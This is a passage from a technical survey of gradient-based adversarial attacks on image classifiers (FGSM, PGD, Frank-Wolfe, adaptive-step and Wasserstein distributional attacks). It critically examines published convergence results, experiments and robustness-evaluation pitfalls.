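After the FGSM step, the gradient is (0.2, −0.6). The absolute values of its entries sum to 0.8 and its inner product with (1, 1) is −0.4, so the gap is 1.2. The oracle returns (1, −1), and a step with γ = 2/3 reaches (1, −1/3), where the loss is 1.2, which counts as an error. The attack found this error one step sooner than PGD did only because its step was longer; a PGD step of 4/3 from (1, 1) would have reached the same point. The gap is 0 at the true maximum, (1, −1), which this schedule approaches but never reaches.

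*Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives* (Lacoste-Julien, 2016) gives the condition under which the gap bounds the remaining error. For raising a loss, the condition is that xₜ lies in a convex part of the allowed set on which the loss is concave. Then no point in that part has a loss more than G(xₜ) above the loss at xₜ. Along the edge u = 1 the loss is linear, and the gap of 1.2 at (1, 1) equals the rise from 0.4 to 1.6. At (0, 0) the gap is also 1.2, but the loss can rise by 1.6. The bound fails there because the loss isn't concave over the whole box.

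Lacoste-Julien also proves that, with a Lipschitz gradient and a suitable γ, the smallest gap in the first t steps shrinks at least as fast as a constant over √t. Halving the guaranteed gap takes four times as many steps. Chen and colleagues extend the rate to momentum, but their constant grows as momentum increases. At the setting they use in their experiments, where each new gradient gets a weight of 0.1, their bound is about 2.6 times as large as without momentum, so any speed-up from momentum has to be shown by experiment. The proofs do not cover ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous and so not Lipschitz. Chen and colleagues respond that batch normalization, a common network component, makes the loss considerably smoother.

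### A zero gap is not a worst case

The gap is zero when every pixel either has a zero gradient or is at the bound its gradient points to. An attack that reaches such a point has no first-order gain left and has good reason to stop, but a better point may exist elsewhere. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a survey of the Frank-Wolfe literature, treats the gap in nonconvex problems as a local property with no general relation to the distance from the global optimum.

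Widening the budget in the two-pixel example from 1 to 1.5 creates a local maximum where an attack can get stuck. At the corner (−1.5, 1.5) the gradient is (−0.2, 1.4), which points into the corner, so the gap is 0. The loss there is 0.6, well below the level needed for an error. At the opposite corner, (1.5, −1.5), the gap is also 0, but the loss is 3.0. An attack that starts where u is below 0.25 and v is above 1.25, which is about 5% of the box, always ends at (−1.5, 1.5), whether it takes PGD steps or Frank-Wolfe steps. The gap is also 0 at the interior point (0.25, 1.25), where the gradient vanishes and the loss is only 0.25.

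A vanishing gradient is more worrying in practice. If a network is so confident in the true label that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero, the Frank-Wolfe gap is already zero at the clean image. The gap also scales with the loss, so dividing the loss by 1,000 divides the gap by 1,000 without changing any of the model's errors. Comparing raw gaps between two models can therefore mislead.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, nevertheless found the gap informative within one model. They call it the first-order stationary condition and use it to measure how far an attack is from converging. They trained an eight-layer network on PGD examples from CIFAR-10, attacked the test images with ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255, and sorted the results into 20 groups by gap, from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the gap. For 20 individual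 images, the gap fell toward zero over the steps, while the loss levelled off at very different values. The gap is therefore a more practical measure of convergence than the loss, because its target is zero for every image, while nobody knows in advance what loss an attack should reach.

Their formula for the gap assumes that every pixel can move by ε in both directions, but a black pixel can't get darker. If the gradient of such a pixel is negative, the formula still counts ε|gᵢ| as available gain, so the computed gap stays above zero even at the best valid image. Limiting the oracle to valid brightness values fixes this.

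A large Frank-Wolfe gap is better evidence than a small one, because it shows that the attack stopped early or that the gradient is changing too fast for the attack to settle. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) used large gaps as evidence in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. TRADES is a training method that penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and attacked images. With identical settings on CIFAR-100 but different random seeds, one network had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while another had 28.7% and 10.4%. Anyone choosing by PGD accuracy alone would have picked the second network, which is worse under AutoAttack. In runs like the second, the Frank-Wolfe gap jumped during training while PGD accuracy barely moved.

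### The experiments of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which lower the loss for a chosen wrong label, on two undefended networks. The MNIST network had six layers and 99.3% accuracy, and they attacked 1,000 images that it classified correctly. They also attacked 250 ImageNet images on Inception V3, a standard network at the time. The table gives the average number of steps per attack and the average largest pixel change, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

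| Data set | Attack | Success | Steps | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | FGSM | 21.5% | 1 | 0.300 |
| | PGD | 100% | 6.2 | 0.277 |
| | Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100% | 4.0 | 0.279 |
| | Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 3.3 | 0.256 |
| ImageNet, ε = 0.05 | FGSM | 1.2% | 1 | 0.050 |
| | PGD | 100% | 8.7 | 0.049 |
| | Iterative FGSM with momentum | 100% | 5.0 | 0.049 |
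| | Frank-Wolfe with momentum | 100% | 4.8 | 0.019 |

The clearest result is FGSM's failure on ImageNet, where it found the target label for 1.2% of the images using one gradient, while multistep attacks found it for all of them using a handful. Frank-Wolfe needed fewer steps than PGD, but this saving is harder to credit to Frank-Wolfe because PGD ran without momentum. Compared with the iterative attack that used momentum, Frank-Wolfe needed 0.7 fewer steps on MNIST and 0.2 fewer on ImageNet. Because every multistep attack succeeded on every image, the experiment can't show which one would give the tightest upper bound on a robust model's adversarial accuracy.

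Most of the smaller change on ImageNet, which Chen and colleagues present as the key advantage of their method, follows from the step size. They used γ = 0.1, so five steps from a clean image can move a pixel by at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the 0.05 budget. That is 0.02, almost exactly the reported average. PGD used steps of 0.03 and could reach the full 0.05 in two. They tried no PGD step size below 0.01, which is twice the length of the first Frank-Wolfe step, so they did not check whether PGD with smaller steps would have done as well.

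Keeping the perturbation small does not improve an estimate of adversarial accuracy. An error at the edge of the budget counts as much as one near the clean image, and an attack that leaves part of the budget unused can miss errors. With γ fixed at 0.1, even 20 steps in a constant direction use only 88% of ε.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts add that the size of the perturbation depends on the model. They ran 20 Frank-Wolfe steps at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and divided the Euclidean length of each perturbation by ε√n, the length of a perturbation that moves all n pixel values by ε. The ratio was low for standard networks but close to 1 for networks trained on PGD examples, across three architectures. The perturbation is a weighted average of sign vectors, so it stays near a corner of the box when the gradient's signs hold steady and shrinks when they flip, because the vectors then partly cancel. If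 the first step has γ = 1, a ratio of exactly 1 means that no sign changed and the attack never left the FGSM point. Two steps, the second with γ = 2/3, give a ratio of about 0.95 if 10% of the signs flip and 0.86 if 30% do.

### The 2025 evaluation

*Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Korotkova and Katrutsa, 2025) compares PGD with several Frank-Wolfe variants on three undefended models: logistic regression on MNIST, and a ResNet-56 convolutional network and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10. One variant adds momentum. Another, the away-steps method, tracks the corners that make up the current average and can reduce the weight of the worst corner instead of moving toward a new one.

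The accuracy comparisons use a sum-norm budget. These results are for ResNet-56 at ε = 64/255, with a clean accuracy of 94.37% and 3,072 colour values per image.

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy | Values changed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 94.26% | 2,937 | 162 ms |
| Frank-Wolfe | 1 | 92.88% | 1 | 1.3 ms |
| PGD | 10 | 94.19% | 2,957 | 1,305 ms |
| Frank-Wolfe | 10 | 92.08% | 2.8 | 12.8 ms |
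| Frank-Wolfe, momentum | 10 | 92.13% | 2.0 | 12.8 ms |
| Frank-Wolfe, away steps | 10 | 92.10% | 2.8 | 3,895 ms |

Frank-Wolfe does best on both accuracy and time, and the variants' added complexity brings almost no benefit. Accuracy hardly falls because the budget is tiny. It allows a total change of 0.25, enough to shift one colour value by a quarter of its range, whereas the usual maximum-norm box at 8/255 allows a total of 96. Korotkova and Katrutsa also list FGSM, which leaves 20.9% accuracy at the same ε, but its maximum-norm budget allows 3,072 times as much total change.

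The gap between PGD and Frank-Wolfe comes mostly from the choice of step, not from projections. PGD changed almost every colour value, so it can't have used the steepest ascent step for the sum norm, which changes only one. To first order, putting the whole budget on one value raises the loss by up to ε times the largest |gᵢ|, while spreading it evenly raises the loss by ε times the average. PGD with the steepest ascent step and α = ε would have made the same first move as Frank-Wolfe.

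The reported times are also doubtful. FGSM took 154 ms on ResNet-56, about 120 times as long as one Frank-Wolfe step, although both compute one gradient and neither needs a sum-norm projection. The gap more likely comes from how the code processes batches of images than from the methods themselves, and Korotkova and Katrutsa say that they timed the away-steps method one image at a time. On the Vision Transformer, ten steps took 4.0 seconds with PGD, 4.8 with plain Frank-Wolfe and 3.9 with the momentum version.

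The transformer's row for ten Frank-Wolfe steps looks like a copying error. Its four accuracies and its 2.8 changed values are identical to those in the ResNet-56 row. If the row were correct, accuracy would fall from 97.21% after five steps to 92.08% after ten, while the momentum variant stayed at 97.22%. Without that row, Frank-Wolfe's lead over PGD on the transformer is at most 0.07 points.

On logistic regression, where one step is close to exact, one and three Frank-Wolfe steps left 87.22% and 87.21% at ε = 0.5.

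Frank-Wolfe lost an earlier comparison in the same norm. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) tested a sum-norm Frank-Wolfe attack and steepest ascent PGD against a new version of PGD that moves a chosen share of the pixels at each step. The new version did far better than both on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Moving one pixel at a time was too sparse. According to the paper, Frank-Wolfe's step sizes also put too much emphasis on the first steps, which makes it easier to end in a poor local optimum. The early steps can have this effect even though the first sign vector has little weight in the final average, because they are the longest and determine where the attack computes all its later gradients.

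## Sign steps as gradient steps with adaptive step sizes

PGD and Frank-Wolfe attacks use the gradient's signs because the sign vector is the steepest ascent direction under a maximum-norm budget. There is also a simpler way to read the sign. Any nonzero number divided by its own size gives its sign, so

α · sign(gᵢ) = (α/|gᵢ|) · gᵢ.

The sign step for pixel i, α·sign(gᵢ), equals an ordinary gradient step with step size α/|gᵢ|. With g = (3, −1) and α = 0.1, the two pixels have step sizes of 0.033 and 0.1, and both move by 0.1. *Adapting Step-size* (Tao, Bao and colleagues, 2023) used this identity to describe FGSM and its multistep versions as gradient methods with an unusual step-size rule.

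### Three attacks as gradient methods

The ordinary projected gradient method uses one step size η for all pixels:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + ηgₜ ).

(Tao and colleagues call this method PGD, although the attack of that name takes sign steps.) AdaGrad, a method for training networks, gives each coordinate its own step size, which depends on all of that coordinate's gradients so far:

ηₜ,ᵢ = α / √(g₀,ᵢ² + g₁,ᵢ² + … + gₜ,ᵢ²),

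where gₜ,ᵢ is entry i of the gradient at xₜ. Dropping every term of the sum except the last leaves α/|gₜ,ᵢ|, which turns AdaGrad into the basic iterative method. The three correspondences are:

- **FGSM:** x′ᵢ = xᵢ + (ε/|gᵢ|) · gᵢ, a single gradient step.
- **Iterated FGSM (I-FGSM):** xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = Clip( xₜ,ᵢ + (α/|gₜ,ᵢ|) · gₜ,ᵢ ). PGD has the same rule.
- **FGSM with momentum (MI-FGSM):** mₜ₊₁ = μmₜ + gₜ/‖gₜ‖₁, then xₜ₊₁,ᵢ = Clip( xₜ,ᵢ + (α/|mₜ₊₁,ᵢ|) · mₜ₊₁,ᵢ ).

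In the momentum version, m starts at zero and accumulates gradients, each divided by the sum of its absolute entries. The decay factor μ sets how long old gradients influence m. Since m includes earlier gradients, Tao and colleagues are imprecise when they say that all three rules use only the current gradient.

### Why fixed sign steps may not converge

An ordinary gradient step gets shorter near a smooth maximum because the gradient shrinks, but a sign step keeps its length. For example, the loss −x² has its maximum at 0. If an attack starts at 0.3 and takes sign steps of 0.2, it moves to 0.1, overshoots to −0.1, returns to 0.1, and keeps alternating between these two points forever.

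The steps overshoot because the step size grows near the maximum. The gradient is −2x, so the step size is 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 at x = 0.3 and 0.2/0.2 = 1 at x = 0.1. A gradient step of size 1 takes x to x − 2x = −x, which is just as far from the maximum on the other side. A constant step size of 1/3 would have divided the distance to the maximum by three at every step.

Two other rules also fix this example. One shortens the t-th sign step to 0.2/√t, and the other is AdaGrad with α = 0.2.

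| Steps taken | Fixed sign steps | Shrinking sign steps | AdaGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.041 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.074 | 0.014 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −0.026 | 0.005 |

Shrinking the steps does not always help. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, point to simple convex problems on which sign steps fail, and note that proofs of convergence need extra assumptions such as smoothness. For example, the loss −|u − v| − ½|u + v| of two pixels u and v has its maximum at (0, 0). If we start at (0.6, 0.2), the gradient is (−1.5, 0.5), and on the other side of the line u = v it is (0.5, −1.5). Its components have opposite signs in both cases, so sign steps keep u + v at 0.8 and the loss can't rise above −0.4, whatever the step sizes. AdaGrad avoids this because its divisors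 include earlier gradients. After it crosses the line, the pixel with the larger gradient moves further, and u + v falls.

The flaw is often harmless in an attack. If the loss keeps rising toward the edge of the box, clipping holds the pixel there. PGD reached the exact maximum of the two-pixel loss u + 0.2v − 0.8uv this way. The flaw matters when the best value of a pixel lies inside its range and the loss is just short of the level that causes an error.

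### The adaptive attacks and their guarantee

Tao and colleagues' AdaI-FGM replaces the sign with a step size based on accumulated gradients. One version uses AdaGrad's rule, another uses a moving average of the squared gradients, and a third divides the whole gradient by the average of its past absolute sums. A small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero. AdaMI-FGM adds the term μ(xₜ − xₜ₋₁), which repeats a fraction of the previous move.

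For AdaMI-FGM, they prove that the loss at the average of the points x₁, …, x_T falls short of the maximum over the allowed set by at most a constant divided by √T. The proof assumes that the allowed set and the gradients are bounded, μ is below 1, α is proportional to 1/√T, and the loss is concave on the allowed set. It does not cover the last point, which is the one the attack returns.

Concavity is the most important assumption, because an attack can't get stuck in a poor local maximum if the loss is concave. But it fits cross-entropy badly. As long as no ReLU unit switches on or off, a ReLU network's scores are linear in x, and the cross-entropy of linear scores is convex. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026) defend the assumption by arguing that the allowed set is small, but a convex loss is still convex on a small set.

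### Transfer and adversarial accuracy

The experiments on these attacks mostly measure transfer from the attacked network, the source, to another network, the target. This is a sensible test when the attacker can't see the target's weights. An evaluator measuring the adversarial accuracy of a known model has its weights, and gives up most of that information by using another model's gradients.

Accuracy under transfer is still an upper bound on adversarial accuracy, but it can be too loose to be useful. In the 2026 experiments of Tao and colleagues, AutoAttack examples computed on ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255 fooled ResNet-50 on 99.5% of images and Inception v3 on 13.9%. This shows only that the adversarial accuracy of Inception v3 is at most about 86%. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, attacked an Inception v3 network directly with ten I-FGSM steps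 at the same budget and fooled it on all 1,000 images.

On a known model, an evaluator can check the label after each step and keep any input the model misclassifies, so extra steps never loosen the upper bound on adversarial accuracy. Carlini and colleagues advise adding steps until the success rate levels off, then doubling the number to confirm that nothing changes. A transfer attacker can't check the target's labels this way, so extra steps may raise the source model's loss while making the perturbation less effective on the target.

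### Single-step and multistep attacks under transfer

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that FGSM transferred better than the stronger iterated attacks. They perturbed 1,000 ImageNet images at ε = 16 and tested them across four networks: two copies of Inception v3 with different initial weights, a variant of v3 with a different activation function, and Inception v4. The table gives averages over the twelve source-target pairs, with the range in brackets.

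| Attack | Transfer rate | Error rate on all images |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54% (47–59%) | 51% (45–55%) |
| Basic iterative method, 20 steps | 39% (30–46%) | 46% (40–51%) |
| Iterative, toward the least likely label | 12% (9–15%) | 31% (27–35%) |

The transfer rate counts only images on which the attack fooled the source, while the last column counts every image, including those the target gets wrong without any attack. FGSM leads the basic iterative method by 15 points in transfer rate but by only 5 in the last column, so much of its lead comes from which images are counted. FGSM caused errors on 62–70% of images on its own source, against 73–79% for the basic iterative method, and the images on which a crude attack succeeds are probably easier to attack on other networks too. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterated attacks overfit to the source's weights, but they did not test this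 explanation.

Dong and colleagues developed MI-FGSM to get the strength of a many-step attack without losing transfer between models. They used 1,000 images that all their networks classified correctly, a budget of 16, ten steps and μ = 1, which gives all past gradients equal weight. These are the success rates with Inception v3 as the source.

| Attack | Inception v3 (source) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
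|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Across all four sources, I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in two of the twelve pairs of ordinary networks. When the attack averaged the scores of three source networks, I-FGSM always transferred better than FGSM. It fooled the fourth network on 44–72% of images, compared with 36–46% for FGSM and 70–88% for MI-FGSM. This fits the overfitting explanation, since a perturbation that has to fool three networks can rely less on the quirks of any one of them.

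Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the perturbation may also explain part of the difference. Their multistep attacks use α = ε/T, so sign flips shrink the perturbation, as they do in Frank-Wolfe attacks. If seven of a pixel's ten steps go up and three go down, the pixel changes by 0.4ε, compared with ε under FGSM. Momentum makes the signs flip less often, which makes the perturbation larger.

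Momentum is not important for evaluating a known model. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled Inception v3 on every image. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that the basic iterative method, PGD and the momentum method are unlikely to give very different results, and recommends attacks that work differently.

### Results for the adaptive attacks

Tao and colleagues ran the same kind of test in 2023, again with ten steps and ε = 16. When adversarial examples were transferred from Inception v3 to Inception v4, the AdaGrad version of AdaI-FGM had a success rate of 45.7%, compared with 21.2% for I-FGSM and 44.0% for MI-FGSM. Adding momentum, as AdaMI-FGM does, raised the rate by only half a percentage point. AdaMI-FGM did better than MI-FGSM in six of the twelve transfers between ordinary networks, but worse in all twelve transfers to adversarially trained networks.

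AdaI-FGM's large gain over I-FGSM may come from its larger steps rather than from the accumulated gradients. For pixels whose gradient is not negligible, its first step has length α = 1/16, which is almost the whole budget if brightness runs from 0 to 1 and half of it if brightness runs from −1 to 1. Each I-FGSM step is a tenth of the budget. A comparison with longer I-FGSM steps would have separated the two effects.

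AdaMI-FGM also raised the source model's loss faster than MI-FGSM did, but it didn't transfer better overall. Tao and colleagues conclude that solving the maximization problem more accurately doesn't necessarily improve transfer. The results also don't show which attack best estimates adversarial accuracy, because nearly all of them made the source model misclassify more than 98% of images.

### How many steps transfer best?

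Recent studies disagree about the best number of steps, partly because they vary different things. Tao and colleagues (2026) found that the success rate of I-FGSM examples transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 fell from 37.1% with two steps to 15.5% with twenty. They attribute the drop to step sizes that do not decay, and they propose a rule under which a pixel's step size never grows. Adding this rule to MI-FGSM raised success on Inception v3 from 36.3% to 41.3%, but they also tuned a factor that multiplies the step-size constant by two to four. An existing attack that randomly transforms the image at every step reached 98.2% without the rule, so the step-size rule has a minor influence on transfer.

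*Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) likewise reports that I-FGSM transfers worse as steps are added, and that momentum delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. I-FGSM did not always beat FGSM on these audio-visual models, even when attacking the source model.

By contrast, *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) found that attacks without momentum usually do best at about 50 steps and then level off, so the usual ten-step test underrates them. The paper kept the step size at ε/10 as the number of steps grew. Fifty steps can therefore move a pixel a total distance of 5ε, which leaves room to reverse early mistakes and still reach the edge of the budget. With α = ε/T, the total distance is ε for any number of steps.

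The same rise and plateau appear in a much harder setting. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) describes targeted attacks on six commercial models that process images and text. The average success rate rose from 69.5% at 100 steps to 85.5% at 300, then was 82.5% at 400 and 84.5% at 500. With 100 image pairs per model, the one-point difference between 300 and 500 steps is six attacks out of 600, too few to show a decline. The experimenters chose 300 steps after seeing the success rates on the targets, but *SoK* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate attacks on unseen models, points out that a real attacker cannot know the best number in advance.

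## Wasserstein attacks that share one budget across the data set

The attacks described so far give each image its own budget ε, so a smaller perturbation of one image doesn't allow a larger one of another. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) lets the attacker share one budget across the data set, so that only an average of the perturbation sizes has to stay within ε. The attacker can then make small changes to images that are easy to push into an error and larger changes to the rest. FGSM and PGD are the special case in which the limit applies to each image separately.

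### Two indices: between images and within an image

The average comes from the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two data sets are. We can think of each of the N images as a pile of earth of weight 1/N, and turn one data set into another by moving the piles. Moving a weight w over a distance D adds wDᵖ to a total, and the Wasserstein distance is the p-th root of the smallest possible total. The distance D between two images is the r-norm of their difference if they have the same label and infinite otherwise, so the attacker can't change any labels.

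If image j moves as a whole by a change of size eⱼ, the attacker is within the budget whenever

( (e₁ᵖ + … + e_Nᵖ) / N )^(1/p) ≤ ε.

The index p controls how freely the budget moves between images, and r controls how freely it moves between the pixels of one image. (Here r is the index of the norm within an image, which was p in the formula for steepest ascent.) With p = ∞, the average becomes the largest eⱼ, so every image has the budget ε, as in the pointwise threat model. With p = 2, the average is the root mean square, which gives a distributional threat model in which one image can change by more than ε if others change by less.

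Adversarial accuracy under a distributional threat model is the lowest accuracy the attacker can reach within the shared budget. It can't exceed the pointwise value for the same ε and r, because changing every image by at most ε also keeps the average change at or below ε. Whether the attacker can break one image depends on how much of the budget the others use, so adversarial accuracy is no longer a count of robust images.

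With p = 2, the budget puts no fixed limit on the change to any single image. An attacker who leaves 99% of the images unchanged can change each of the others by 10ε, which is almost a third of the brightness range at ε = 8/255. A small ε is supposed to prevent changes that large, because they are visible and may alter what the image shows.

Bai and colleagues also give a statistical reason for this threat model, though it is weak for images. New images from the same source will differ from the test set, but if the source lies within a distance ε of the test set, the worst case within that distance covers it. The bound they use for the distance between a sample of N images and its source shrinks like N^(−1/n), where n is the number of pixel values per image. For CIFAR-10, a hundred times as many images would lower the bound by only 0.15%.

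*Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) uses the term "Wasserstein adversarial attack" in another sense, to mean an attack that compares two individual images by their Wasserstein distance.

### The first-order theorem

Let V(ε) be the highest average loss the attacker can reach with budget ε. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017), an early paper on this threat model, calls training against this attacker intractable for deep networks at arbitrary budgets. One way around this is to replace the budget with a fixed-weight penalty on each change. But as Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, the chosen weight corresponds to some budget, which may not be the intended one.

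The 2023 attack relies on a theorem from Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020). In *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, they calculated how much the value of an optimization problem changes when the assumed distribution is slightly wrong. They applied the result to option prices and regression, and proposed measures of neural networks' robustness to adversarial examples.

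Write gⱼ for the whole loss gradient at image j and Γⱼ for its dual norm, and let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For p > 1, the theorem gives

V(ε) = V(0) + εΥ + o(ε), where Υ = (average of Γⱼ^q)^(1/q).

The term o(ε) is an error that becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks. Up to an error of the same kind, the following perturbation reaches the maximum:

x′ⱼ = xⱼ + eⱼvⱼ, with eⱼ = ε(Γⱼ/Υ)^(q−1),

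where vⱼ is the steepest ascent direction at image j for the r-norm. Bai and colleagues assume that the loss is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. This is a weaker condition than the Lipschitz gradient in the Frank-Wolfe proofs.

Moving image j by eⱼ along vⱼ raises its loss by eⱼΓⱼ to first order, so the attacker maximizes the average of eⱼΓⱼ while keeping the average of eⱼᵖ at or below εᵖ. This is the steepest ascent problem in the p-norm with images in place of pixels, so the formula for eⱼ has the same exponent, q − 1.

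Suppose p = 2 and the data set has two images whose gradients have dual norms 1 and 3. Then q = 2 and Υ = √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.236.

| | Dual norm | Size, separate budgets | Predicted gain | Size, shared budget | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | ε | ε | 0.447ε | 0.447ε |
| Image B | 3 | ε | 3ε | 1.342ε | 4.025ε |
| Average | | | 2ε | | 2.236ε |

The squares of the two sizes under the shared budget average ε², so the attacker uses exactly the budget, and the predicted gain is 12% larger than with separate budgets. Sharing would make no difference if both gradients had the same dual norm. If only one image in a hundred had a nonzero gradient, sharing would make the predicted gain ten times as large.

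The earlier bound on the error of one step still holds despite the larger change to image B. If the gradient is β-Lipschitz, the linear approximation is wrong by at most ½βeⱼ² at image j. These errors average at most ½βε² when p = 2, so one step falls short of the maximum average loss by at most βε². The theorem alone doesn't establish how small ε must be. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends the expansion beyond the first-order term.

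### From the theorem to FGSM and PGD

The attack puts the prescribed move in place of PGD's sign step, and Π now projects onto the set of changes within the shared budget:

xⱼ ← Π( xⱼ + α(Γⱼ/Υ)^(q−1) vⱼ ).

Its one-step version is W-FGSM and its multistep version is W-PGD. Bai and colleagues use four combinations of the indices.

| p | r | Step for image j | Pointwise attacks with this step |
|---|---|---|---|
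| ∞ | ∞ | α · sign(gⱼ) | FGSM, PGD |
| ∞ | 2 | αgⱼ/‖gⱼ‖₂ | Fast gradient method, Euclidean PGD |
| 2 | ∞ | α(‖gⱼ‖₁/Υ) · sign(gⱼ) | none |
| 2 | 2 | αgⱼ/Υ | none |

When p = ∞, the exponent q − 1 is 0, so the factor (Γⱼ/Υ)^(q−1) is 1 for every image. If r = ∞ as well, vⱼ is the sign vector, and the attack is FGSM if it takes one full step and PGD if it takes many shorter ones.

With p = r = 2, the attack takes ordinary gradient steps with one step size, α/Υ, for the whole data set, so images where the loss is steeper get more of the budget. Euclidean PGD instead divides each gradient by its own length, which discards the differences in steepness between images.

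The projection is harder to do exactly. A perturbed image can end up closer to some other original than to its own, so computing the true Wasserstein distance requires finding the matching between original and perturbed images that minimizes it. Bai and colleagues found this too slow and paired each image with its own perturbed version. This can only overstate the distance, so the attack stays within the budget. If the average size D of the changes exceeds ε, the projection multiplies every change by ε/D. For example, changes of ε and 1.5ε have a root mean square of 1.275ε, and the projection shrinks them to 0.784ε and 1.177ε.

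This rescaling differs from the clipping that PGD uses. If two pixels of an image have changed by 1.25ε and 0.5ε, clipping gives ε and 0.5ε, while rescaling by the largest change gives ε and 0.4ε. The update is therefore PGD at p = r = ∞ only if Π clips.

An evaluator needs gradients for the whole test set before moving any image, because Υ is an average over all of them. Each image needs as many gradients as in PGD, and Bai and colleagues report that 50 steps take between 1 and 12 hours per network on one GPU. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies the same update to neural networks that trade to offset financial risk, with price paths in place of images. It also proposes a variant that updates the size and direction of each path's perturbation separately under the shared budget.

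### A loss that leaves misclassified images alone

The choice of loss matters more when images share a budget. Raising the loss of an image that is already misclassified wastes a gradient computation in a pointwise attack, and in a distributional attack it also takes budget from other images.

Cross-entropy wastes the budget in this way. With two labels and a margin m, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and its slope has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m). If a correctly classified image has a margin of 3, a misclassified image has a margin of −3, and both margins respond equally to a perturbation, the slope magnitudes are 0.047 and 0.953. With p = 2, the first image changes by 0.07ε and the second by 1.41ε, so almost the entire budget goes to an image that the model already misclassifies.

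AutoAttack also uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. Let z_y be the score of the true label and z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ the three highest scores. Then

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other label) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change this loss. It is negative for a correctly classified image and positive for a misclassified one. Bai and colleagues' rectified version, ReDLR, equals DLR on correctly classified images and is zero on the rest. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, both losses are −0.5 if the true label has the highest score. If the true label has the second-highest score, DLR is 0.5 and ReDLR is 0. Since ReDLR is flat on misclassified images, their gradients are zero and the attack spends nothing further on them. (Neither ratio is continuous where the top three scores tie, so the theorem's Lipschitz assumption can fail there.)

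Bai and colleagues compared the three losses on CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The table gives average accuracies, with p = 2 for the shared budget.

| Norm within an image | ε | AutoAttack, pointwise | Shared, cross-entropy | Shared, DLR | Shared, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| Euclidean | 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

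In the maximum norm, every perturbation that AutoAttack found at ε also satisfies the shared budget, so adversarial accuracy under the distributional threat is at most 57.66% on average. The figures obtained with cross-entropy and DLR, 61.32% and 79.00%, are loose upper bounds that make this stronger threat look weaker than the pointwise one. Without the pointwise result for comparison, an evaluator could have overestimated robustness.

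DLR may do worst because of the images it has already made the model misclassify. If the true label ranks fourth or lower, DLR exceeds 1 and grows without limit as the top three scores approach each other. An attack can therefore greatly raise the average loss without causing any new errors.

With ReDLR, the drop in accuracy from the pointwise to the distributional attack varied widely between networks. At ε = 8/255, one network fell from 51.6% to 29.7% and another from 43.9% to 37.9%, which reversed their ranking. The first network's accuracy was 51.2% under the distributional attack at 4/255, close to its 51.6% under the pointwise attack at 8/255, so sharing the budget lowered its accuracy about as much as doubling it.

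### Surrogate losses can rank models wrongly

ReDLR is still a surrogate loss, and Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, show that no useful surrogate is free of the problem. They ask which losses put models in the same order as adversarial accuracy does, if one model counts as worse than another when its worst-case average loss is higher. The order must agree for every data set, every budget and every pair of models. They prove that only losses of the form

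a · (1 if the label is wrong, 0 if it is right) + b_y

have this property, where a is a positive constant and b_y depends only on the true label. The result holds for every p from 1 to ∞, including the pointwise threat model.

Such a loss must be constant over all correct outputs, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. But a loss that takes only two values for each label has zero gradient wherever the gradient exists. First-order attacks need a nonzero gradient, so they must all use a loss that sometimes ranks models wrongly.

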